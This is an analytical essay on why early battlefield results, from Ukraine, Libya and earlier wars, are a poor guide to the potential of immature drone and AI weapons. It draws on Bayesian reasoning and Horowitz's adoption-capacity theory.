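# How militaries misjudge immature AI weapons from early battlefield performance

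## What does it mean to misjudge a weapon from its first battles?

Armed forces often send new weapons into combat before the technology works reliably and before anyone has settled how to fight with it. British tanks on the Somme in 1916 are the best-known case. Drones, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that helps steer them and find targets, have had a similar start in the wars since 2020. Other governments watch these battles because peacetime offers no good substitute. Sterling writes in *Other People's Wars*, a 2021 history of how the US military studied foreign conflicts, that even the most detailed exercises and wargames do not truly simulate combat. Military staffs use what they see to decide what to buy, what to scrap and how to retrain. They may dismiss a weapon that only needed time, or rebuild a force around one that worked once under favourable conditions.

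### Immature weapons and integration

An immature weapon is one that a military uses in combat while its technology, or the training, tactics and supply it needs, is still being developed. The definition includes training and supply because a machine can work perfectly and still achieve little without them. A drone with a good camera does not help an infantry company that has no trained pilot, no spare batteries and no way to tell the artillery what the camera shows. Integration is the work of fitting a weapon into units, training, tactics, communications and supply so that soldiers can use its abilities.

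The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires the armed services to develop doctrine, tactics, training and logistics for these weapons as well as hardware and software. The causes of failure it lists include human error, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations, as well as malfunctions and coding errors. Several of these causes lie outside the machine, so a weapon can fail in battle even when it works as designed.

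Officials have long measured a technology's maturity with technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in an operational environment). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the scale suits hardware better than AI, whose performance can drop unpredictably in new conditions. The levels also don't explicitly account for data quality or how far people trust the system. The scale also works poorly for studying early combat, because a weapon that did well in one battle arguably qualifies for level 9, even if only one unit knows how to use it and the enemy has not yet had time to respond.

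### From remote control to autonomy

Autonomy is the share of a weapon's task, such as navigating, finding a target or attacking it, that the weapon does without a human. Most drones in Ukraine have little of it. The typical one is the FPV (first-person view) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using the view from its camera, usually to crash it into a target. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the team behind one FPV hit at three to six people. The team includes a pilot for each drone sent, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack. The attack depends on an unbroken link between drone and pilot. Hills, distance or electronic warfare (the jamming or deceiving of radio and satellite signals) can cut that link,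 and the drone then usually falls or drifts off course.

In terminal guidance, a human chooses the target, and software keeps the drone on it if the link drops during the last stretch of the flight. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that some Ukrainian weapons can now finish an attack after jamming cuts the signal in the final kilometre. The directive counts terminal guidance as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks.

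Automatic target recognition is software that picks out objects such as vehicles in a camera's picture. It can mark them for the pilot, who still decides whether to attack, or pass them to a weapon that then attacks. CSIS describes target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. One drone can combine several of these functions. In June 2025, Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drones could correct their course after losing the signal and rank targets using their own computer vision.

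Full autonomy is at the far end. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that this definition depends on the human's role and has little to do with the technology's sophistication. The common shorthand therefore describes that role. A human "in the loop" selects the targets, a human "on the loop" can watch and stop the weapon, and a human "out of the loop" does neither.

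By that test, autonomous weapons are old. Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have fielded them since the early 1980s. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that aims and fires by itself. A 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, adds the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot air defences. The Israeli Harpy, which has targeted enemy radars since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it.

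These older systems follow rules that programmers wrote, and they mostly look for things that are easy to tell apart from their surroundings, such as a missile in an empty sky or a radar that is transmitting. With machine learning, developers instead show a model many examples, such as pictures of Russian tanks, and the model learns its own way of recognising them. A loitering munition carrying such a model can fly to an area and check images until one matches. This extends autonomous attack to cluttered terrain, where no one could write out the rules in advance.

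AI also brings a new way to fail, because a model can go wrong when conditions differ from its training data and may give no sign of it. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany. A weapon that is mature in one theatre is therefore not necessarily mature in another. Retraining on local data helps, but Wood and Hamilton (2026) warn in *Winning by the Rules* that testing a new version can take longer than building the one after it, and that small changes in the data can shift a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. A weapon's owner may also replace its software within months, leaving an outsider's assessment out of date.

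Sources disagree about how far along this range the newest weapons are. The hardest to place is the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that appeared in Ukraine in February 2025. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous and that it can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, though the same paper also describes the drone as fully autonomous. Some of this confusion comes from definitions. By end-to-end autonomy, CSIS means a system that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A cruder weapon could fall well short of that and still pass the directive's test. Governments have not agreed on an international definition. In June 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to update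 the directive within 90 days, but in late September Wood and Hamilton still described the directive's existing review process as in force.

Operators also choose how much of a weapon's autonomy to use, and film of a strike does not show whether a person or the software picked the target. Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate with one another, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still made the final decision on each attack.

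AI decision-support systems are a separate category: they sort data and propose targets or plans to human commanders, but don't fire weapons. The best-known American one, the Maven Smart System, grew out of a project that began in 2017 to sift drone video with machine learning, because analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Ukraine's Delta started in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas, and it now combines feeds from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians' reports.

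The typical danger with this software is automation bias, the habit of trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Horowitz worries less about drones than about senior leaders who rely on such tools without understanding them. Researchers have rarely studied automation bias in military settings. One exception, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries, and found some evidence that the cadets better understood AI's strengths and risks. That is mildly encouraging, but we can infer little from a survey of cadets about generals in the middle of a war.

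CSIS wants the legal definition of an autonomous weapon to cover targeting software too, since a program that assigns targets to drones may soon choose them. That is a reasonable argument for regulators, but it is better to judge the combat performance of drones and targeting software separately because the evidence differs. Video can show a drone hitting a tank, but the value of a targeting system depends on how many of its proposals were right and what the staff would have found without it, neither of which is visible on video.

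### Underinvestment, overreaction and hindsight

Underinvestment means spending less on a weapon, or reorganising less for it, than the evidence available at the time justified. Overreaction means spending more, reorganising more or giving up more existing strength than that evidence justified. An army that disbands artillery units to pay for drones can overreact even if the drones are cheap. A government can also make both errors with the same weapon, for example by buying thousands of drones but neglecting the pilots and repair shops they need.

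Both errors concern what a military does, not what it believes about a weapon or how the weapon later turns out. Yang, in *Other People's Wars*, a US Marine officer's review of Sterling's book, highlights a related distinction. An observer *draws* a lesson by reaching a valid insight about a foreign war, but an organisation has *learned* it only when its behaviour changes. There can be a large gap between the two. Alderman and Narus (2011), in a conference report on the Chinese military also titled *Other People's Wars*, concluded that one could firmly link a lesson Chinese leaders had noted to an adjustment they then made only in limited cases.

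Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, clips of Javelin missiles destroying Russian tanks convinced some observers that the tank was becoming obsolete. In *U.S. Military Observers And Why They Are Needed In Ukraine*, Griffiths (2023) argued that closer analysis and the Leopard tanks then on their way into service cast doubt on this view. He also noted that US Army leaders had not changed their modernisation priorities, so the belief had little effect on the army's spending. But an army's failure to change doesn't always mean it rejected a lesson. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, American officers argued for almost a decade about what their observers had seen, and the army changed little before the First World War. Griffiths blames unclear conclusions and doubts about the war's relevance to America, but also tight budgets.

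Officials sometimes plan their spending first and then cite a battle to justify it, so a purchase made soon after a battle may have very little to do with it. Jefferson Davis, the US Secretary of War in the 1850s, cited the Crimean War as proof that the country needed more masonry forts. He credited forts with holding off the French and British assaults at Sevastopol and gave less weight to the attackers' poor coordination.

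How a weapon later turns out is the least reliable guide to whether a military misjudged it, because a judgement is a mistake only if it was poor on the evidence available at the time. Suppose a staff correctly gives each of four new weapons a one-in-four chance of proving decisive and funds a modest trial of each. On average, one of the four will prove decisive, and a historian who writes about that one will mistake the staff's sensible caution for underinvestment. The historian will probably not write about the other three. Studying only expensive failures creates the opposite error, because it makes reasonable bets look like overreaction.

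Later success is also weak evidence that an early judgment was right. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, in which Egyptian anti-tank missiles destroyed about 100 Israeli tanks on the first day, Major General Donn Starry concluded that the tank still dominated the battlefield. The US Army invested accordingly and developed a new doctrine, which Griffiths credits with winning the Gulf War of 1991. Starry may well have been right, but the 1991 victory doesn't show that he was, because it came nearly two decades later against a different enemy.

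"Available" information has to include both what a military had on file and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise any military could excuse its mistakes by not looking for evidence. This standard is harder to apply to recent wars than to old ones, because much of what governments knew about the weapons of the 2020s is still secret, while historians can read a war ministry's papers from 1920. Verdicts on recent choices therefore have to be more provisional.

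### Users and observers

A military that fights with a new weapon knows things that foreign militaries do not, such as how many drones never reached the target, which crews had proper training and what broke. It can also test fixes almost at once. Wood and Hamilton say that Ukraine has adapted platforms, software and tactics within days. States that watch from outside get less information, and what they get is more favorable to the weapon. Griffiths notes that propagandists on every side play up success and hide failure. Intelligence agencies concentrate on larger strategic questions, and what they do learn about the fighting is often too highly classified to reach the people who write military concepts.

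Even getting observers close to the fighting has rarely solved this. Sterling's ideal is to place neutral observers with all the warring sides at once, but the United States seldom managed this in his four cases. During the Crimean War, local commanders delayed American officers, who reached the front just as the siege of Sevastopol ended. In the Russo-Japanese War, Japan kept US Navy officers away from the waters off Port Arthur, so they relied on Japanese liaison officers and on other foreigners who had seen the fighting. The Navy still concluded that the war had confirmed its belief that massed capital ships win fleet battles. Sending more observers did not always help either, because their reports could contradict each other and make the important findings harder to identify.

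Griffiths compared three American missions and concluded that prompt public reports and backing from senior leaders mattered more to a mission's success than battlefield access and the timing of the visit. By success, he mainly means that the mission changed the US military, which could happen even if its observers had misread the war.

Users also have blind spots. They see their own side far better than the enemy's, and they are asking a narrower question, whether the weapon helps in their own war. A state under attack may be right to spend heavily on a crude weapon that helps hold the line this month, while a state on another continent, with a different enemy and years to prepare, may be right to buy only enough for training and experiments. Before copying either side, the distant state needs to know why the weapon worked. Griffiths, for example, wanted observers to establish whether the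 Javelin, poor training or bad doctrine caused Russia's tank losses.

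## Why does early combat say so little about a weapon's potential?

People trying to explain why a weapon worked or failed usually know only the outcome at first. A drone attack can fail because the motor cuts out, a hill blocks the signal or the pilot searches the wrong tree line. These failures look alike from a distance, so observers may doubt the drone when the real problem was a badly briefed pilot.

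### How one result mixes several causes

In an invented example, a drone sortie succeeds only if the drone launches and flies properly (probability 0.8), the radio link survives (0.4), the crew finds a target (0.6) and the drone hits it (0.5). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the sortie's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.096, or about 10%.

Now suppose the army keeps the same drone but puts its antennas on higher ground, trains its crews for longer and has scouts pass them likely targets. The link survives 80% of the time, and crews find a target 80% of the time. The success rate rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.256, or about 26%. Because the probabilities multiply, one weak step can hide how well the others work. A drone that never missed would have raised the first army's success rate only to 19%.

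The enemy and the terrain also affect early combat results, since jamming and hills cut links and camouflage hides targets. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine*, which draws on interviews with Ukrainian and Australian experts, reports that units in lightly defended sectors come to see small drones as highly effective, while units facing dense jamming find the same drones fragile. Each view is accurate for the unit's own sector. Organisation matters as much, because a detached drone team that works outside its brigade's artillery planning may launch a few drones, lose some and conclude that drones are nothing special.

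The war for western Libya in 2019–20 came close to being a real version of the invented experiment. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) follows both the UN-recognised government in Tripoli and General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army. At first Haftar's forces had Russian Pantsir air defences, supplied by the United Arab Emirates, and shot down so many government drones that drone operations stopped. In November 2019 Turkey sent the government surface-to-air missiles and KORAL jamming systems. The jammers blinded Haftar's air defences, and the government's drones resumed striking targets. Observers reporting in October 2019 and the following spring could have reached opposite conclusions about the same type of aircraft.

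Skill and technology can also make each other more effective, so it is hard to separate their contributions. The analyst Stephen Biddle attributes the American-led coalition's extraordinarily low losses in the 1991 Gulf War to this interaction, an explanation restated in the Institute for Defense Analyses' *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging, but it took skilled crews to exploit those mistakes. In US Army exercises, opponents who made few mistakes usually beat American units that had M1A1 tanks, as in the war, even though the opponents were simulating older T-72s. Chinese military documents on the war noted the need for better soldiers, but according to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), their main lesson was the need for joint operations built on new technology. That lesson credits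 technology for results that also depended on the skill gap.

A weapon's worth depends on its price as well as its success rate, even when that rate is measured correctly. Russia's Shahed attack drones hit their targets less than 10% of the time, but CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* judged them the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal.

### How far one campaign should move an observer

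Suppose an observer thinks a new weapon is equally likely to be promising, meaning it would do well once an army had integrated it, or a dud, meaning it never would. The weapon then disappoints in its first campaign. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the observer compares how likely a promising weapon and a dud each were to disappoint.

The figures are again invented. Say that a promising weapon would disappoint 70% of the time if the army had integrated it badly, and that a dud would disappoint 90% of the time. The observer's belief that the weapon is promising should become:

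(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.35 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.44

After seeing a poorly integrated weapon fail, the observer lowers the probability that it is promising only from 0.50 to 0.44. If the army had integrated the weapon well, a promising one might have failed only 20% of the time, and the same failure would have lowered the probability to 0.18. Success is also weak evidence when the enemy is weak, because almost any weapon may do well, but it is stronger evidence against a strong enemy, where a dud would rarely succeed.

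| First campaign | Chance of this result if promising | Chance if a dud | Belief afterwards (from 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, badly integrated | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Failure, well integrated | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Success against a weak enemy | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Success against a strong enemy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |

Outsiders often do not know how well the army had integrated the weapon. An observer who thinks good and bad integration equally likely should use the midpoint of the two cases, a 45% chance that a promising weapon disappoints. After a disappointing debut, that observer would put the probability that the weapon is promising at 0.33. Learning that the crews were poorly trained would raise it to 0.44, and learning that they were well trained would lower it to 0.18, so a visit to a training ground may be as informative as another report from the front.

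Weak evidence also leaves people close to their original views. After the victory over a weak enemy, a sceptic who began at 0.20 should be at 0.27, and an enthusiast who began at 0.80 should be at 0.86. They still disagree, though neither is reasoning badly. This may partly explain why both sides of the argument over cheap drones have found proof for their views in three years of campaigns in Ukraine, as the US Army War College article *Drones and the Changing Character of War* observes.

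### Why more sorties do not remove the error

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, but it still measures only the drone's success rate as one army used it. After 1,000 sorties by the first army in the invented example, an analyst could place that rate between about 8% and 11%. The same drone could reach 26%, but 10,000 sorties flown the same way would only narrow the range around the lower figure.

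A second drone might have an unreliable motor (0.5) and poor accuracy (0.3) but be flown by an excellent army, whose links survive 80% of the time and whose crews find targets 80% of the time. Its success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.096, the same as the first drone's. Training and tactics could raise the first drone's success rate a great deal but the second's only a little. An analyst who counts only hits could not tell the two apart, however many sorties each flew, and would need a record of the stage at which each sortie failed.

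Adding up reports from many units can make a judgment less accurate. Suppose ten units all report disappointing results with the same badly integrated weapon. If the observer treats these as ten independent failures and applies the 70% and 90% figures each time, belief falls from 0.50 to about 0.07. But the units had the same short training course and faced the same jammers, so once one had failed, the other nine were likely to fail for the same reason. If they were bound to fail or succeed together, the ten reports count as one, and belief should fall only to 0.44.

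### What outsiders get to see

Most observers do not even have a fair sample of hits and misses. Over 1,000 sorties, the first army would score about 96 hits and the better-trained one about 256. Each could publish 50 clips of hits, and the two sets would look the same because they leave out the number of attempts. The Australian Army Research Centre calls this problem visibility bias and says that the war in Ukraine has produced more footage than any earlier war, and that people generalise about whole systems from exceptional cases.

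The war in Libya looks different when drone strikes are considered alongside drone losses. Observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes there between April and November 2019, and the UN's envoy called it "the largest drone war in the world". Calcara and colleagues point out that the government had lost 22 of its 24 drones by mid-2020. They also warn that reports from recent wars may be embellished, biased or fraudulent, and they compared several sources for each claim. Such comparisons help less when the sources all repeat one army's press office.

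Armies' own totals also need care. The Australian Army Research Centre repeats reports from July 2025 that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, with about 2.2% of the country's military personnel, accounted for 31.8% of Russian soldiers killed on Ukrainian soil. The force may well be very effective, but the comparison leaves out the infantry who held the line that kept Russian soldiers within reach, and other units that may have found or pinned down some of the targets. To judge the force's contribution fairly, an analyst would need to estimate how many of these Russians would have survived if the same money and people had gone to artillery.

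Makers have their own reasons to report results selectively. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that defence contractors and the armed services both gain from overselling AI and undervaluing the human work behind it. A few firms and offices benefit from a purchase, while its costs fall on many people who have little reason to check the sellers' claims. AI's complexity also makes those claims hard for outsiders to check.

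### Results that go out of date

Even a correct explanation of a weapon's early performance can come too late to be useful. Buzzard (2026) made more than 30 trips to Ukraine as head of the American and NATO commands that support its forces. In *Are the United States and Its Allies Learning Quickly Enough*, he reports that Russia keeps answering Ukraine's changes to drones, software and jamming with its own. The Australian Army Research Centre measures these cycles in weeks, while Western armies take years to update doctrine and procure equipment.

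A weapon's performance may also change because of something outside the weapon. Russia had been flying long-range drones over Starlink, the commercial satellite network, which let pilots steer them by live video far beyond the front. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted that use, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In the invented chain, halving the link's survival from 0.8 to 0.4 cuts the better army's success rate from 26% to 13%, although its drones and crews are as good as before. An observer who had recorded only the earlier rate would now be wrong by a factor of two, but a record that success depended on the link would still be accurate.

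### Whether the lesson transfers

Even accurate, recent results can mislead if they come from a different kind of war from the one the weapon was meant for. After 2001, American drones found and struck targets in Iraq and Afghanistan with little interference. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, grants that by this measure any evaluation would be "unequivocally positive". But the drones and their networks were meant for a major war, and these opponents could not spoof their signals or seriously contest the air. Russian forces later showed in eastern Ukraine that they could interfere with American drones electronically. As with the weak enemy in the Bayesian example, two decades of such success should change our estimate of how drones would perform in a major war little more than one year would. *The drone revolution?* notes that most studies of drones' effectiveness centre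 on America's wars of intervention, so much of the academic evidence has the same flaw.

Ukraine is a harder test, but people disagree about how hard. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, compare drones with medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the states that had once trained good infantry had collapsed. They argue that Russia failed at combined arms, in which infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft cover each other's weaknesses, never won control of the air, and gave drones easy targets by holding static positions. They expect drones to be "dangerous but limited" against a force that moves quickly and hunts down the operators. The two had called drones revolutionary a year earlier, so they were not defending an old position. Their argument still rests on a prediction, since they acknowledge that no large forces with drones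 have yet fought each other in open movement.

In *“We Fight Differently” Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) replies by citing an exercise in Bavaria in April and May 2026. Ukrainian drone teams joined the force opposing an American armoured brigade, which had its standard jamming and counter-drone equipment. The drones found the brigade's moving vehicles within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised, and simulated strikes then wiped out the brigade. Controllers had to return vehicles to keep the exercise going. The result undermines the idea that an American attack would by itself have made drones marginal.

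The exercise is weaker evidence about the drones themselves. Andreasen, who coordinated the Ukrainian participation and had hoped that a defeat would push the army to buy and train faster, credits the result mainly to how the Ukrainians fought. They combined constant reconnaissance and specialised crews with direct communication between units and a shared picture of the battlefield in Delta. The exercise is therefore better evidence about integration and what a brigade without it can expect. The strikes were also simulated, so they can't show how many warheads would have failed to stop a tank.

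Distance can also make a weapon's record in one war a poor guide to its use in another. *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, studied a possible war over Taiwan and found that American forces would need drones with long range and endurance, which will cost more than those used in Ukraine, Libya or Nagorno-Karabakh. A drone that cannot reach the battle is useless there, however well it performed elsewhere. The report also advises Taiwan to build large numbers of cheap FPV drones to use against troops coming ashore, so the lesson from Ukraine may apply to Taiwan but not to American forces in the same war.

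In the Foreign Affairs article *America's Drone Delusion*, Bronk (2025) applies a similar objection to the whole comparison with China. Neither side in Ukraine has won air superiority, and neither has managed large-scale combined-arms manoeuvre since mid-2023. Cheap short-range quadcopters have done well under those conditions, few of which would exist in a war fought mainly by ships and aircraft. That doesn't justify ignoring Ukraine, and Andreasen complains that officers say "we fight differently" as a reflex. Each lesson needs to be checked separately. *Adaptation War* (2025), from the American policy group SCSP, recommends that the Pentagon set up a process for translating lessons from Ukraine to the Pacific and other theatres.

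China has the same problem. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how its military applies observations from Ukraine to training, procurement and force structure. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls this the most systematic effort of any outside power, but limited because China is not fighting the war. A system that spreads lessons quickly will also spread the mistaken ones.

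### Why AI makes early results harder to read

Lindsay gives a more general reason to expect trouble when armies use AI in battle. Machine learning produces predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. A useful prediction requires good data and human judgement about what to predict and what to do with the answer. Businesses get both from stable institutions, such as shared data standards, enforceable contracts and agreed goals. Armies at war lack this stability because wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies hide and lie, and allies and factions quarrel over their goals.

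Lindsay tests this against eight conditions for successful automation from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include a clear link between inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples, clear feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. War meets few of them well, though it often tolerates error. If AI speeds up war, it also speeds up the changes that make AI unreliable. Lindsay therefore expects AI to do best in the parts of war that most resemble peacetime work, such as logistics, administration and intelligence analysis. Some combat tasks can also suit AI if doctrine and routine have made them stable.

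Current models handle long chains of reasoning much better than those of 2023, so one of the eight conditions now rules out less. A long war also produces data. The war in Ukraine has produced a great deal of it, and target recognition is already routine there. The argument remains strongest for the opening months against an unfamiliar enemy, before anyone has collected the images or agreed on how to use the system. Outsiders form their first impressions in those months, but a model that fails then may work well a year later.

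### When early combat should count heavily

A good argument against this caution is that the alternatives to combat have a worse defect. Lindsay retells how David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that its software relied on assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, so no one could test it realistically before its first use. Ordinary military software became reliable only because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and crews left debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam.

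Parnas was explaining why a system that had to work the first time would fail, but the same facts make combat indispensable for weapons that can be fixed and used again. A developer's trial includes the jammers the developer thought of, but a real enemy will look for others. Buzzard calls combat "the ultimate test" and wants armies to keep using its results in training and experiments. Haelig, drawing on the political scientist Stephen Rosen, adds that wartime testing works only if the army's measure of success fits its strategic goal. An army that counts destroyed vehicles may perfect a weapon for destroying them while losing ground.

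Early combat results deserve the most weight when a promising weapon and a poor one would have produced very different results. A failure should count heavily if trained crews had the supplies and support they needed, or if the cause is a physical limit, such as a range too short for the theatre. A success should count heavily if the enemy was competent, expected the weapon and had time to respond, and even more heavily if the weapon kept working after several rounds of countermeasures. A state already at war with that enemy doesn't have to judge whether the results would carry over to a different one.

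Estimating how often a weapon works requires a fair sample of attempts and a count of the total, but a single case can show that something is possible. If a jammer brings down a drone that its maker described as immune to jamming, the claim is false, however many other drones got through. Operation Spiderweb provided little evidence about the average performance of small quadcopters, but it proved that an attacker could bring them within reach of bombers deep inside Russia. An air force that parks its bombers in the open therefore doesn't need to know the hit rate before it starts building shelters.

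## What does adoption-capacity theory say about early failure and success?

In the invented drone example, an army got far more from the same aircraft by improving its training and support. Adoption-capacity theory tries to explain why some states can make such changes and others can't. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build a new technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. Wealthy states have the advantage when an innovation is expensive, but their bureaucracies often struggle when it requires major changes in doctrine.

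### Money and organisational capital

Horowitz uses the term "financial intensity" for what an innovation costs to adopt. It depends mainly on unit price and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses.

Organisational capital, a military's ability to change, is harder to measure. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz uses three indicators. The first is how broadly a military defines its main task, which he judges from internal documents. A broader definition should make it easier to adapt. The US Marine Corps, for example, defines its job more broadly than the Army does. The second is spending on experiments, which should also help. The third is age, counted from the last change of regime or the last major war the state lost. Older militaries should find it harder to adapt, because organisations grow rigid with age.

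A state can adopt an innovation successfully only if it has the money and organisational capital that innovation requires, so money alone can't make up for rigid habits. Innovations that require a lot of either spread more slowly. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the existing balance of power, while cheap ones tend to threaten it. Innovations that require major reorganisation give the first state to master them a longer lead.

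Horowitz's dissertation, also titled *The diffusion of military power*, lists countering an innovation, forming alliances and shifting towards neutrality as alternatives to adopting it. A state that buys few attack drones is therefore not necessarily underinvesting, since it may have spent the money on jammers or may rely on an ally's drones.

### Carriers, bombs, battleships and suicide attacks

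Horowitz chose cases that require different amounts of money and organisation. Carrier warfare requires a great deal of both. After the Second World War, more countries acquired carriers than learned to fight with them. A review of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes his finding that most countries came to prefer countering carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles over acquiring their own.

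Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require little military reorganisation, because even a crude bomb is enormously powerful. Many states that could have built them relied on an alliance with the United States instead. Horowitz expects the cost to fall as information spreads and more scientists gain nuclear experience.

Battleships fall in the middle on both counts. The dreadnought, the all-big-gun battleship of the early twentieth century, was much better than earlier battleships. This helped Germany gain on Britain, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

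Suicide bombing costs little, but a group that adopts it must change how it recruits and trains. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz notes that long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not adopt it. Al-Qaeda, which had little operational history to unlearn, did. Although it had money, weapons and committed members, it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa. Horowitz concludes that "sometimes desire is not enough to adopt an innovation".

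### When has a weapon shown its worth?

Horowitz's account of how innovations spread starts from the demonstration point. An innovation reaches this point when a state's action first makes "the potential of its full capabilities" reasonably well known to other states. For nuclear weapons, this was Hiroshima. Other states then choose how to respond, and money and organisational capital largely determine which of them adopt the innovation.

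An immature weapon's first battles don't meet this definition, because neither its users nor its observers know its full capabilities yet. The theory therefore starts roughly where the problem of interpreting early combat ends. Horowitz lists a state's information about an innovation among the influences on its choice, alongside geography, threats and domestic politics. But that leaves open how states form their beliefs about a new weapon and why those beliefs are wrong when they are.

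Horowitz's cases suggest that the more an innovation depends on new ways of organising, the less its first use is likely to reveal. Using a nuclear bomb takes comparatively little skill, so other governments learned most of what they needed to know from one explosion. According to Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Royal Navy, which was the best in the world at using battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 and at first wanted its aircraft to act as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies later turned carriers into mobile airfields. A foreign officer who studied the British carrier in 1918 would have seen a useful accessory to the battleship.

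The Yale review objects that carriers kept evolving, so it is hard to identify a single demonstration point or even to treat them as one innovation. The same is true of drones. A demonstration point is also far easier to date in hindsight, because people at the time can't know whether a weapon has already shown its full capabilities.

### What the theory implies for early results

If organisational capital affects how well a state uses an innovation, a first user that lacks it will get poor results, which observers may blame on the technology. An unusually capable first user can lead them to overrate the technology. Horowitz's own measurements are vulnerable to this problem because he uses the first mover's level of organisational capital to estimate how much an innovation requires. That estimate could be badly off if the first mover had not yet learned to use the innovation.

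A state can also read the evidence correctly and still be unable to act on it. Suppose a weapon is worth 100 units to any state if it is promising and nothing if it is a dud, and the hardware costs 20. Reorganising to use it costs a flexible army another 20 and a rigid army another 60. If p is the probability that the weapon is promising, adoption pays when:

p × 100 > cost of hardware + cost of reorganising

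The flexible army should adopt once p exceeds 0.40, and the rigid army only once it exceeds 0.80. These figures are invented, and the formula treats organisational capital as a cost, whereas Horowitz treats it as a threshold.

Suppose both armies start with a belief of 0.50 that the weapon works and see the campaign results from the earlier Bayesian example. A success against a weak enemy raises p to 0.60, and a failure by badly integrated units lowers it to 0.44. In both cases the flexible army should adopt and the rigid one should wait. The rigid army should adopt only after a success against a strong enemy, which raises p to 0.86, and the flexible army should wait only after a failure by well-integrated units, which lowers it to 0.18. An army whose reorganisation would cost 90 should not adopt even if it is certain the weapon works, because the total cost would be 110 and the weapon is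 worth 100.

An unchanged budget is therefore poor evidence that a military misread a battle. The rigid army reaches the same conclusion about the battle as the flexible one but finds it harder to change. If it made a mistake, it may have done so years earlier, by cutting the experiments and training that would have made change easier.

### Belief or capacity?

If a military fails to act because it doubts the weapon, better evidence should change its spending and doctrine. If it fails to act because it lacks capacity, its spending or doctrine should change only when it gets more money or more freedom to reorganise, however good the evidence is.

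| What holds the state back | After better evidence | After more money or freedom to reorganise |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the weapon | Purchases and doctrine both change | Little changes |
| Too little money | Training and doctrine may change, but purchases stay small | Purchases rise |
| Too little organisational capital | Purchases may rise, but units fight as before | Units start to fight differently |
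| No need for the weapon | Little changes | Little changes |

Rising purchases can hide a shortage of organisational capital. The Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme, launched in 2023, would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that it had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. The programme also brought no new doctrine or organisation, so units received drones without guidance on how to use them.

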